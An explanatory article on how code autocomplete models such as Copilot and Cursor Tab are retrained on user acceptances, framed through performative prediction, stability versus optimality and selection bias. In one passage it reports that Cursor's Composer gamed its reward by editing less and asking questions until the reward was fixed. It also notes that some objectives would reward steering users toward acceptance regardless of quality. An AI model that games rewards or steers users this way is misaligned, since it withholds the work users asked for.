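# Performative stability of autocomplete models retrained on the acceptances they induce

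## How autocomplete models are retrained on what users accept

An autocomplete system suggests the next stretch of text while a person is writing, and inserts it if the person presses a key, usually Tab. Phones and email programs do this for prose, and code editors do it for programs, where one suggestion can range from a few characters to a set of linked edits across a file. The suggestions come from a suggestion model, which in current products is a language model. An acceptance is when a user inserts a suggestion. Developers log what the model suggested, in what context, and what the user did with it, and some of them retrain the model on this acceptance log.

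Unlike most machine-learning models, such as those that forecast rain, an autocomplete model affects what it predicts. Users accept some of its suggestions, which changes what they write, so each new version is trained partly on text that the previous version influenced. Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models that change their own training data. Its central concept is performative stability, which a model has if retraining it on the data its own deployment produces returns the same model.

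### From keystroke to training example

Suppose a developer working on a shop's checkout code types `total = sum(` and pauses. The editor's client, the software on the developer's machine, gathers the lines around the cursor and usually much more context. In *copilot internals* (2022), Parth Thakkar inferred from the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, that its client was also sending the model material from other files, and he read the client's source code to see how. Copilot's newer model also receives recently viewed snippets and a history of the user's latest edits.

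The model returns `item.price for item in cart)`. Often the editor doesn't show the suggestion, either because the developer has kept typing and it no longer fits, or because a display rule, which decides whether to show a suggestion, holds it back. At JetBrains, which makes code editors, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that 31% of generated suggestions reach the screen and users accept 31% of those, or roughly one in ten of all generated suggestions.

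When a suggestion appears as grey text after the cursor, the developer can press Tab, press Escape or keep typing. Engineers decide how each response is logged. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the rule used by the makers of RLinf, an open-source training framework. Their client records `accepted=True` when the user presses Tab, and `accepted=False` when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. The log therefore doesn't distinguish a user who was still reading from one who was annoyed by the suggestion. Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams count accepted, dismissed and ignored Copilot suggestions separately, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). They also count accepted and retained characters, meaning those that the user has not reverted 30 seconds or 5 minutes after accepting. If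 a developer accepts a suggestion and two minutes later changes `price` to `net_price`, a log of acceptances alone still shows a success, while the five-minute count shows a partial one.

One log entry can become several kinds of training example. It can pair a context with the text the next model should produce there, or pair a context and a suggestion with the label "accepted" to train a classifier. It can also pair the suggestion with a score, which the model learns to increase. A suggestion that was never shown has no outcome to record.

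### Parameters, loss and fixed points

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a context into a suggestion. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss on a collection of examples called the training data. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that already works, usually with a smaller and more specialised dataset.

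Each round of retraining produces a new model from the data people generate while using the current one. A fixed point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose programmers can write some operation in style A or style B, and the model has a single parameter, the share of its suggestions that use A. If the model never suggested A, 30% of the code would still use it, and every extra 10 percentage points of A in the suggestions add 5 points of A to the code. Retraining sets the parameter to the share of A in the code. A model that starts at 90% leads to code with 75% A, so the next model suggests A 75% of the time, and the two after that 67.5% and 63.75%. The share approaches 60%, the fixed point, where the code also contains 60% A and retraining changes nothing.

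### Where acceptances enter

The simplest way to retrain an autocomplete model on what users accept is to fine-tune it on the accepted text. GitHub announced in *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. This data includes outputs that users accepted or modified. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub had already trained on interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and says this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The policy doesn't specify the training method. If GitHub fine-tunes directly on accepted outputs, each new model learns to reproduce suggestions that users accepted from earlier models.

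Older suggestions can also get into fine-tuning data less visibly. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025), GitHub's Kevin Merchant and Yu Hu describe first fine-tuning a model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model mostly left unfinished code alone and did worse than an untuned one. They then recorded internal volunteers' live editing sessions, and fine-tuning on those worked. They do not say whether the volunteers had an assistant switched on while recording. If the volunteers did, some of the edits recorded as human began as model output.

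A developer can also leave the suggestion model unchanged and train a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) cite Thakkar's finding that Copilot's filter in 2022 was a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability. Its 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. They guess that the formula predicted acceptance, but nobody outside GitHub knows what signal it was trained on.

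JetBrains has published much more about its version. De Moor and colleagues train one classifier that determines whether to call the suggestion model and another that evaluates the finished suggestion. Accepted suggestions are the positive examples, and ignored or rejected ones are the negative examples. In A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare the results, the second classifier raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the language. The share of code that came from completion fell by 10% to 14%, but with about 160 to 280 users per test, those drops were not statistically significant.

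To collect training data for a new classifier, JetBrains engineers have to switch off the old one, which would otherwise bias the labels. They do this sparingly because users notice, so their training set for the filter is small. The classifier that blocks calls to the model stopped about 20% of the requests that reached it, but generations per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the gap to dependence between successive completion events. Withholding a suggestion changes what happens later in the session, which is a small, measured case of a model altering its own data.

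Developers can also keep acceptance data out of training and use it only to choose between finished models. Merchant and Hu describe training dozens of candidates a month, testing the best on a small percentage of real requests, and comparing how often users accept or hide the suggestions. Over the summer of 2025 they tested nearly thirty candidates and shipped none. Selection still creates a feedback loop, though a weak one, because people accustomed to the current model judge its successor.

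The remaining route, reinforcement learning, uses each user's response as a reward and changes the model's parameters to increase that reward. Cursor, a code editor, has the best-documented example.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's engineers wanted a high acceptance rate because unwanted suggestions interrupt the user's work. They considered a separate filter viable but preferred to change the suggestion model itself, so that the decision to show no suggestion could use the model's existing representation of the code.

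Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Suppose a model gains 0.75 points for each accepted suggestion and loses 0.25 for each rejected one. To maximise its reward, it should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss. For a gain of *g* and a loss of *c*, it is *c*/(*g* + *c*). The model doesn't need a separate filter, because showing nothing is one of its possible actions, and training makes that action more likely wherever suggestions tend to lose points. The figures here are illustrative. The production reward is more complicated and also takes account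 of the suggestion's length and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

To raise the average reward J(θ), Cursor uses a policy gradient method. "Policy" here means the suggestion model seen as a rule π(a | s, θ), which gives each action a (a particular suggestion, or none) a probability in each state s (the state of the user's codebase). The policy gradient theorem states that

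∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ],

where R is the reward and the average runs over states and over actions that the policy itself took. In words: for each logged action, find the change in parameters that would make the action more likely, multiply it by the reward, and average. Actions that users accepted become more probable, and those they rejected less so.

The formula holds only if the actions come from the policy being updated. After one update, the existing logs come from the previous model. Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint (a saved version of the parameters) to users and collects new logs, known as on-policy data. In September 2025, deploying a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day if they ran back to back.

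Fresh logs solve only part of the problem, because the formula treats the distribution of states P(s) as independent of the model's parameters θ. In practice, an accepted suggestion becomes part of the codebase, and so part of the next state. A user who has had a month of good suggestions may also accept more readily, which changes the reward for the same suggestion. Frequent redeployment lets training adjust to such shifts after they happen, but the gradient omits the model's role in causing them.

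The new model became Cursor's default. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures come from the same comparison, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was fewer interruptions, which may well be worthwhile. Cursor gives no figures for how much accepted code survived or how behaviour changed over successive rounds.

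RLinf's engineers reproduced the method with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and raised its average score on 1,000 test problems from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. They had too few users, so they took their scores from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and their training problems from an existing dataset. The experiment is decent evidence that the training step works, but it doesn't show how the loop behaves, because the model's output could not change the data it would be given next.

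### GitHub Copilot

Copilot's 2026 model also went through on-policy reinforcement learning, meaning that the model being trained wrote the responses, but no users were involved in that step. The Microsoft teams first fine-tuned a base model on 17,454 examples. They then drew tasks from a stored collection (65,914 in the first phase), had the current model produce eight responses to each, and gave every response a reward of 0 or 1. Automatic checks assigned most of the zeros, for instance when an edit was malformed or made working code fail to compile. A second language model graded the remaining responses for quality, and those containing an edit needed at least 0.8 out of 1 to pass.

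User behaviour affects retraining mainly through A/B experiments lasting 5 to 14 days. The teams put forward 24 candidates over two phases and adopted one only if it delivered its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on measures such as accepted suggestions and retained characters. Acceptances therefore serve more to rule out candidates than as a training target. They can still change training through the engineers' decisions. When an early experiment showed acceptances falling, the engineers added completion examples and another grader to correct the drop.

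Logged acceptances of earlier models' suggestions also influence the reward indirectly, because the teams used them to calibrate the grader. They grouped recorded contexts by whether the user had accepted an earlier suggestion, the user had rejected one, or the model had made none. Over 24 rounds, a software agent compared the grader's verdicts with these outcomes and rewrote the grader's instructions, which cut false negatives by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%. Some training labels also come from Microsoft's own models, including predictions by its strongest checkpoint at the time, so model predictions can enter training without any user involvement.

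Cursor Tab's feedback loop is faster and more direct than Copilot's. A user's keypress can change Cursor Tab's parameters within a couple of hours, with only a reward formula in between. In Copilot's loop, the user's response passes through a grader, an experiment and a human decision, and Merchant and Hu list three major model updates for 2025, in April, May and November. A slower loop may still produce large changes, because each release can differ a lot from the last and users have months to adapt to it.

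Outsiders lack several facts they need to judge either loop. Cursor has not published the production reward, the share of users who receive each checkpoint, the size of a typical update, or whether the cycle continued after September 2025. Microsoft does not name Copilot's base model or grader, and GitHub has not explained how it trains on the data it began collecting in April 2026.

A loop of this kind may or may not settle in any particular product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes applying the Tab method to Composer, Cursor's model for editing files and running commands. Composer made fewer and fewer edits because the reward never penalised code it had not written, so asking the user a question was always safer than editing. The decline stopped only after the engineers changed the reward. Settling also does not guarantee quality.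 The toy model above settles with style A in 60% of the code, twice what programmers would write if it never suggested A, whether A is the better style or the worse one. Anyone who runs or judges such a system therefore needs to find out both whether the loop settles and whether the point where it settles is good for users.

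## Writing the retraining loop down as a mathematical problem

Working out whether a retraining loop settles, and whether it settles somewhere good for users, requires a precise description of the loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that most researchers in the area now use. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on data from one fixed source, whereas *Performative Prediction* lets the source depend on which model is in use.

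### The four ingredients

The parameters θ are whatever retraining can change, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) scores model θ on an observation z, a single training record. The distribution map D takes a model and returns the distribution of records that users produce while that model is running. The developer chooses θ, z and the loss, but usually knows little about D, which depends on how users behave.

Each way of using acceptances fills in these ingredients differently.

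| Use of acceptances | θ | z | Loss | D(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on accepted text | Weights of the suggestion model | A context and the text the user accepted there | Minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that text | Contexts users reach and texts they accept with this model |
| Training a classifier for the display rule | Weights of the classifier | A context, a suggestion, and whether the user accepted it | Error of the predicted chance of acceptance | Suggestions shown, and responses to them, when this classifier controls the display |
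| Reinforcement learning | Weights of the suggestion model | A context and the reward for each action the model could take there | Minus the average reward | Contexts and rewards with this model |
| Choosing between finished models | Which candidate runs | One user's activity during a test | Minus the chosen metric | Activity of users who have this candidate |

Fine-tuning has the simplest retraining step. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, points out that the loss in the first row, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each new model therefore reproduces the frequencies in the log that the previous one generated. Suppose a model suggests two completions equally often in some context, and users accept the first 40% of the time and the second 20% (the numbers here and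 in every worked example below are invented). The log of accepted text contains twice as many copies of the first, so the next model suggests it 67% of the time. The two models after that suggest it 80% and 89% of the time, even though users' acceptance rates for the two completions never changed.

JetBrains partly avoids the loop that the table describes for classifiers. Its engineers collect labels with the old classifier switched off, so they train on D(no classifier) instead of D(θ), although the suggestion model still influences the data. The drawback is that the finished classifier serves users who see fewer suggestions than the users who supplied its labels.

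In the reinforcement learning row, most of z is unobserved, because a log records the reward only for the action the model took.

When developers only choose between finished models, the loss is whatever metric they want to raise, and the best model in an experiment can depend on that metric. *Mellum* (2025), which describes JetBrains' completion model, reports both the acceptance rate and the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all code in the editor that came from completion. JetBrains' display classifier raised the acceptance rate, but the ratio of completed code appeared to fall.

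### Risk, stability and optimality

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, in the loss and in the source of the data. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles with the decoupled risk, DPR(θ, θ′), the average loss of model θ′ on data that users produced while model θ was running.

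Developers routinely estimate decoupled risks. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes an offline test that the Microsoft teams call pseudo-online evaluation. The test sorts recorded contexts by how users responded to an earlier model, and a language model then judges what a new candidate would have suggested in each. The score is a decoupled risk no matter how accurate the judge is, because the contexts come from the earlier model's users. An A/B test gives the candidate to real users, so its result is much closer to the candidate's performative risk. The teams say that their offline results do not perfectly predict the online ones, which could be due to the change in the data or to errors by the judge.

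Repeated risk minimization is the formal version of retraining. At each round the developer fits the model with the lowest average loss on the current data, and then deploys it:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues also study a version called repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes only one training step before deploying again. Cursor's loop resembles this version more than the first.

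A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_PS), so that retraining returns it unchanged. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, where a model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it would itself produce. In general, neither property implies the other.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a developer can test for stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to that data, and seeing whether the current model does as well. Checking optimality requires knowing how users would behave with models that nobody has deployed, which the current log generally doesn't show. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict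 the model. If a team retrains and sees nothing change, that is evidence that its model is stable, but not that it is the best available.

### A worked example: predicting acceptance

Consider a classifier that predicts how likely users are to accept one particular kind of suggestion. Its only parameter is the prediction θ, a number between 0 and 1. The editor displays suggestions more prominently when θ is high, so a higher prediction makes acceptance more likely. Users accept with probability

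p = 0.24 + 0.2θ.

Each observation is y = 1 for an acceptance or y = 0 for a rejection, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)².

For a given log, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the share of suggestions that users accepted. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 0.24 + 0.2θ. A developer who starts with a prediction of 0 sees the following.

| Model | Prediction θ | Actual acceptance p | Performative risk |
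|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.24 | 0.2400 |
| After one retraining | 0.24 | 0.288 | 0.2074 |
| After two | 0.288 | 0.2976 | 0.2091 |
| After three | 0.2976 | 0.2995 | 0.2098 |
| Stable | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2100 |
| Optimal | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.2073 |

The predictions approach 0.30, where users accept as often as the model predicts. Each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the distance to 0.30, so the contraction factor ρ is 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way when users respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves. Their proof requires other conditions too, and it is not obvious that large language models meet them.

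The risk falls steeply after the first retraining and then rises with each later one. The developer would see no warning of this rise in the logs. On the data collected under the prediction 0.24, the next model's loss is 0.2051, an apparent improvement on the current model's 0.2074. But deploying the next model makes users more accepting, and its loss on the data they then produce is 0.2091.

To see why the optimum lies below the stable point, split the average squared error into two parts:

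PR(θ) = p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even when the prediction is exactly right. It is largest when p is 50%, just as a fair coin is harder to call than one that lands heads 95% of the time. The second part is the error in the prediction. At the stable point the prediction has no error, so the whole loss of 0.21 is uncertainty. If the developer lowers the prediction from 30% to 23.3%, the editor displays the suggestions less prominently and acceptance drops from 30% to 28.7%. That is further from 50%, so the uncertainty falls by about 0.0055. The prediction is now too low, which adds about 0.0028 of error, so the total loss falls by about 0.0027.

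Substituting for p gives PR(θ) = 0.24 − 0.28θ + 0.6θ². This is lowest at the exact optimum, θ = 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, and steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. On the log from the stable model, the optimal prediction would have a loss of 0.2144, worse than the stable model's 0.2100. Choosing by loss on current logs would therefore rule out the optimal prediction, whose whole advantage comes from steering.

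The example is a version of the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to show that stability and optimality differ. Their coin's distance from 0.5 is μ plus ε times the distance the model predicts. The stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) from 0.5, and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) from 0.5. In the autocomplete version, μ is 0.16 and ε is 0.2, so the stable prediction is 0.20 below 0.5 and the optimal one is about 0.267 below.

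The symbol ε also stands for the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The formal condition is

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of records moved times how far they move. In the example, raising the prediction by 0.1 changes 2% of responses from 0 to 1. This gives a distance of 0.02, so the sensitivity is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

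Whether the optimal model raises or lowers acceptance depends on users' initial tendency to accept. If they accepted with probability 0.64 + 0.2θ, the stable prediction would be 0.80 and the optimal one 0.90. The optimal model would then overestimate acceptance and so raise it from 80% to 82%. The quality of the suggestions isn't part of the calculation in either case.

### Two ways a model changes its data

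The prediction in this example changes whether users accept a suggestion and nothing else. A suggestion model also changes what is already written when the next suggestion comes. If x is the context and y the user's response, the probability of a record has two factors:

P_θ(x, y) = P_θ(x) · P_θ(y | x).

The model can change which contexts arise, P_θ(x), through the context channel, and how users respond in a given context, P_θ(y | x), through the acceptance channel.

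Researchers use the term "outcome performativity" for a problem with only the acceptance channel. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) illustrates it with a system that predicts whether a student will graduate. The prediction affects the student's chance of graduating but cannot alter their past test scores. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add that this setting also assumes a kind of locality, in which each case's outcome depends only on the prediction for that case. Autocomplete probably violates both assumptions, because accepted text becomes part of later contexts and a run of bad suggestions may well lead a user to ignore the next good one.

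The two channels affect retraining differently. Hardt shows that if the model can fit every context separately, and no context disappears, then changing how often contexts arise does not change the best prediction in any of them, whereas changing how users respond does. Suppose users accept 40% of suggestions in boilerplate (routine, repetitive code) and 10% elsewhere. If accepted suggestions raise the share of boilerplate contexts from 50% to 70%, a model with a separate prediction for each kind of context still predicts 40% and 10%. A model that must use the same prediction for both kinds changes it from 25% to 31%. Real models fall between these cases, and they also learn little about contexts that have become rare.

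The dependence between completion events at JetBrains is the best direct evidence of the context channel. It also prevented De Moor and colleagues from using the ratio of completed code in offline tests, because a different classifier would also have changed what users did next in the editor. Instead, they counted the characters that came from completion, without dividing by the total amount written.

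### What Cursor's formula leaves out

In the policy gradient formula that Jackson and Jain give, neither the distribution of states P(s) nor the reward R(s, a) depends on θ. Allowing for users' responses means writing them as P_θ(s) and R_θ(s, a). The average reward is then

J(θ) = Σₛ P_θ(s) Σₐ π(a | s, θ) R_θ(s, a),

and because θ now appears in three places, its gradient has three terms:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R_θ(s, a)] + E[∇ log P_θ(s) · R_θ(s, a)] + E[∇R_θ(s, a)].

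Cursor's formula is the first term, and the second is the context channel. Suppose users accept a plain loop and a helper function equally often, but the helper function leads to several easy completions later in the file. The first term weights the two suggestions equally, while the second favours the helper function. Cursor's production reward accounts for the chance to jump elsewhere and suggest more, so it may capture some of this effect over the next few moments.

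The third term is the acceptance channel. Suppose users accept a kind of suggestion 24% of the time. That is just below Cursor's illustrative threshold of 25%, so the average reward for showing it is −0.01 and training discourages it. If a month of seeing such suggestions raised acceptance to 28%, the average reward would be 0.03. The first term omits this gain. It also omits the loss when an annoying suggestion causes the user to reject the next few.

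Collecting fresh on-policy data after each update does not supply the second and third terms. If the loop converges, the first term is zero at the point it reaches, but including the other two terms might still increase reward.

The acceptance predictor has the same gap. *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts) splits the gradient of performative risk into one part for the change in the model and one for the change in the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the model part. At the stable prediction of 0.30, the model part is zero and the data part is 0.08, so lowering the prediction would reduce the risk. At the optimum of 0.233, the two parts are −0.107 and +0.107 and cancel.

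*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends reinforcement learning to this case by letting the deployed policy change both the rewards and the transition probabilities between states. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work in this area used repeated retraining, which treats the environment as fixed during each update and therefore aims at a stable but suboptimal policy. Adding the terms that repeated retraining leaves out would not obviously benefit users, because those terms would reward a model for making users more accepting, whatever the quality of its suggestions.

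### Limits of the framework

The framework requires D to respond in the same way each time a developer deploys a given model. If the developer releases model A, replaces it with B and later goes back to A, users must produce the same data as the first time. Users who form habits will produce different data, so the theory needs an extension to handle memory.

D(θ) also describes behaviour after users have finished adjusting. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while borrowers may take years to adjust to a new lending model. Nobody has published how long programmers take to adjust to a new autocomplete model. Cursor gathers data for its next step within two hours of a release, probably before most habits have changed, so its logs contain reactions to both the current model and earlier ones.

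The data depends on how the editor displays suggestions as well as on the model's weights. In one Copilot experiment, Microsoft's teams kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different visual form. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, and the number they accepted did not change significantly. Developers applying the theory should therefore include display settings in θ, or at least hold them constant while comparing models.

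The weights can also matter less than the formula implies, because users see only the suggestions. Two models with different weights but identical suggestions should produce identical data, so in practice it makes more sense to test for stability by comparing what successive models suggest than by comparing billions of parameters. Even then, the distribution map remains unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built one from real deployments, and experiments in the field rely on synthetic data or on real datasets with an invented response added.

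The other limit is that the loss may not measure what users gain. In the acceptance example, the optimal model made users easier to predict. A model fine-tuned on accepted text has a low loss when people accept the text it expects, which could happen because it suggests good code or because everyone has begun to write the same way. Counting retained characters doesn't reliably measure the gain either. Microsoft's teams note that longer suggestions can raise that count even when users keep the same fraction of what they accept. A performatively optimal model is the one that scores best on the loss the developer chose, and with the same users, a different loss can change both the stable model and the optimal one.

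## Correcting acceptance logs for suggestions that were never shown

An acceptance log holds responses only to the suggestions that the display rule let through, so any loss calculated from it is subject to selection bias. This is the error that arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases the developer wants to know about. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, defines the acceptance rate as the share of displayed completions that users accept, and reports a rate of 27%. A display rule that hides more of the doubtful suggestions will raise this rate even if no suggestion gets better.

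In *copilot internals*, Thakkar found that early Copilot ran its filter before the editor contacted the model. When the filter's score fell below 15%, the editor sent no request, so there was no suggestion to examine later. One input was the last character before the cursor. A closing parenthesis lowered the score and an opening one raised it, which is sensible, since a line that ends in `)` is often finished. But a developer who has typed `total = sum(prices)` might want ` * (1 + tax_rate)` next, and this filter's log would contain few such cases. This gap in the log would exist whatever the score predicted. Copilot also had a separate panel that users opened on purpose, apparently with no such filter. Its records could fill part of the gap, though they come from people who had already decided they wanted help.

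### What a rejection records

Responses to the suggestions that do appear are hard to interpret too. A user who presses Escape has seen the suggestion and wants it gone. A user who does nothing may be reading it or thinking about something else. A user who types over it had probably already decided what to write, and may never have looked at it. The "ignored" count in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* combines doing nothing with typing over the suggestion, and RLinf's log doesn't distinguish between any of the three responses.

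The best evidence that these differences matter comes from Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They had earlier asked 21 programmers to label, after the fact, what they were doing at each of 1,096 Copilot suggestions. A classifier that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the programmer's own label raised this to 83.6%. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it suggests that much of what determines acceptance lies outside the suggestion and the code.

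The longer 2023 version of *When to Show a Suggestion?* describes two groups of suggestions that the authors' model rated least likely to succeed. One is single characters such as `:`, which the authors suspect were too small to notice. The other is completions in the middle of a word, such as `agonal()` for someone typing `diagonal()`, who would gain nothing by stopping to read. Rejecting these suggestions doesn't show that the code was wrong, so training a suggestion model as if it did would mislead the model.

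Rejected suggestions can also help. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024), de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi describe a suggested function call that has the wrong arguments but reminds the developer of the function's name. Their plugin, Code4Me, lets users request a completion with a shortcut, and they count every such request as a moment when the user wanted a suggestion. In their test data, 47% of the wanted moments were requests whose result the user rejected, all of which a log of acceptances alone would mark as failures.

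### Filters trained on acceptance logs

Mozannar and colleagues start from the time a suggestion costs or saves. The user spends time reading it, then edits it after accepting or writes the code unaided after rejecting. Showing the suggestion saves time when the chance of acceptance is above

P* = (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

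With invented figures of 3 seconds to read a suggestion, 3 to edit it, 15 to write the text without it, and no waiting time, P* is 3/(15 − 3), or 25%. The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion gives no help. The longer version also gives the threshold without that assumption, and it can be much lower. If reading a rejected suggestion cuts the later writing from 15 seconds to 13, P* falls to 10%.

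The researchers' best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, so their filter compares the predicted chance of acceptance with a fixed threshold. They trained the filter on two weeks of Copilot use by 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python. The log contains 168,807 displayed suggestions and 33,523 acceptances, an acceptance rate of 19.9%, although the paper gives 21.4%. A first model looks only at the code and, if it is confident enough, decides whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates one. Otherwise, a second model scores the finished suggestion. The second model ranks a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78% of the time, compared with 63% for a model that uses only the context.

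On held-out data, the filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. A stricter setting hid 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and expect this to be an overestimate. It is, partly because of an error in the formula. Users had accepted 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which is 4.6% of all displayed suggestions, but the formula subtracts only 4.6% of the acceptances. The correct rate is (22.5 − 4.6)/47.1, or about 38%, and the stricter setting would have hidden a fifth of the suggestions users accepted.

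This calculation is possible only because Copilot had displayed everything that the new filter would hide. Old logs can test a stricter display rule but not a looser one, because they contain no responses to suggestions that were never shown. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) announced "enhanced contextual filtering", which Mozannar and colleagues describe as a minimal version of their method. The problem grows once such a filter is in use, because any later filter that GitHub trained on the resulting log would learn only from suggestions that the first one had let through.

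Code4Me is an example of how the way a log is collected can spoil a filter trained on it. The plugin offered completions automatically only after preset characters, such as a full stop, and anywhere else the user had to ask. Since de Moor and colleagues counted every request as wanted, their training log had no unwanted completions away from those characters. Their best filter reached an average accuracy of 82.7% on stored data. They then let the plugin offer completions at any position and compared filters over two weeks with 34 developers. The acceptance rate was 1.42% with no filter, 1.44% with the best filter and 0.62% with a logistic regression modelled on Copilot's. The test is small and doesn't establish the cause, but the filters were now applied to unrequested completions at positions where their training data had no unwanted ones.

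Acceptance logs may also mislead about the best length for a suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to predict which piece users would most likely accept. Once the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the model rated a piece from the first fifth of the solution most likely to be accepted on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, the top-rated piece was the first token, the smallest unit of text that a language model produces. Some of this preference for short pieces is probably real, because a first line is more likely to be right than a whole function. But Mozannar and colleagues note that the model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot showed, which may have been mostly short.

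### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose a system logs one suggestion in each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard contexts. It shows a short suggestion in 90% of the easy contexts and 70% of the hard ones, and a long suggestion in the rest.

| | Easy contexts: accepted / displayed | Hard contexts: accepted / displayed | Raw acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 450 / 900 (50%) | 140 / 700 (20%) | 590 / 1,600 = 36.9% |
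| Long | 40 / 100 (40%) | 45 / 300 (15%) | 85 / 400 = 21.3% |

Users prefer the short suggestions by 10 points in one kind of context and 5 points in the other, but the raw rates differ by almost 16 points because three quarters of the long suggestions went to hard contexts, where users accept few suggestions of either length. The raw comparison can even favor the wrong length. If users accepted long suggestions 52% of the time in easy contexts and 22% in hard ones, they would prefer them in both, yet the raw rate for long suggestions would be 29.5%, still below the 36.9% for short ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) examines it in recommendation logs.

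The correction gives more weight to records that were less likely to occur. The propensity π₀(a | x) is the probability that the logging system shows suggestion a in context x. To estimate how often users would accept a if the system showed it in all n contexts, divide each response by its propensity and average:

V̂(a) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / π₀(a | xᵢ).

The sum runs over the records in which the system showed a, and y is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise. Suppose users in one context would accept a with probability r. The system shows a there with probability π₀, and each acceptance counts as 1/π₀, so the expected contribution is π₀ × r × 1/π₀ = r, whatever the propensity was. The estimate is (450/0.9 + 140/0.7)/2,000 = 35% for short suggestions and (40/0.1 + 45/0.3)/2,000 = 27.5% for long ones. About half of the raw gap came from differences in the contexts in which the system had shown each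 kind.

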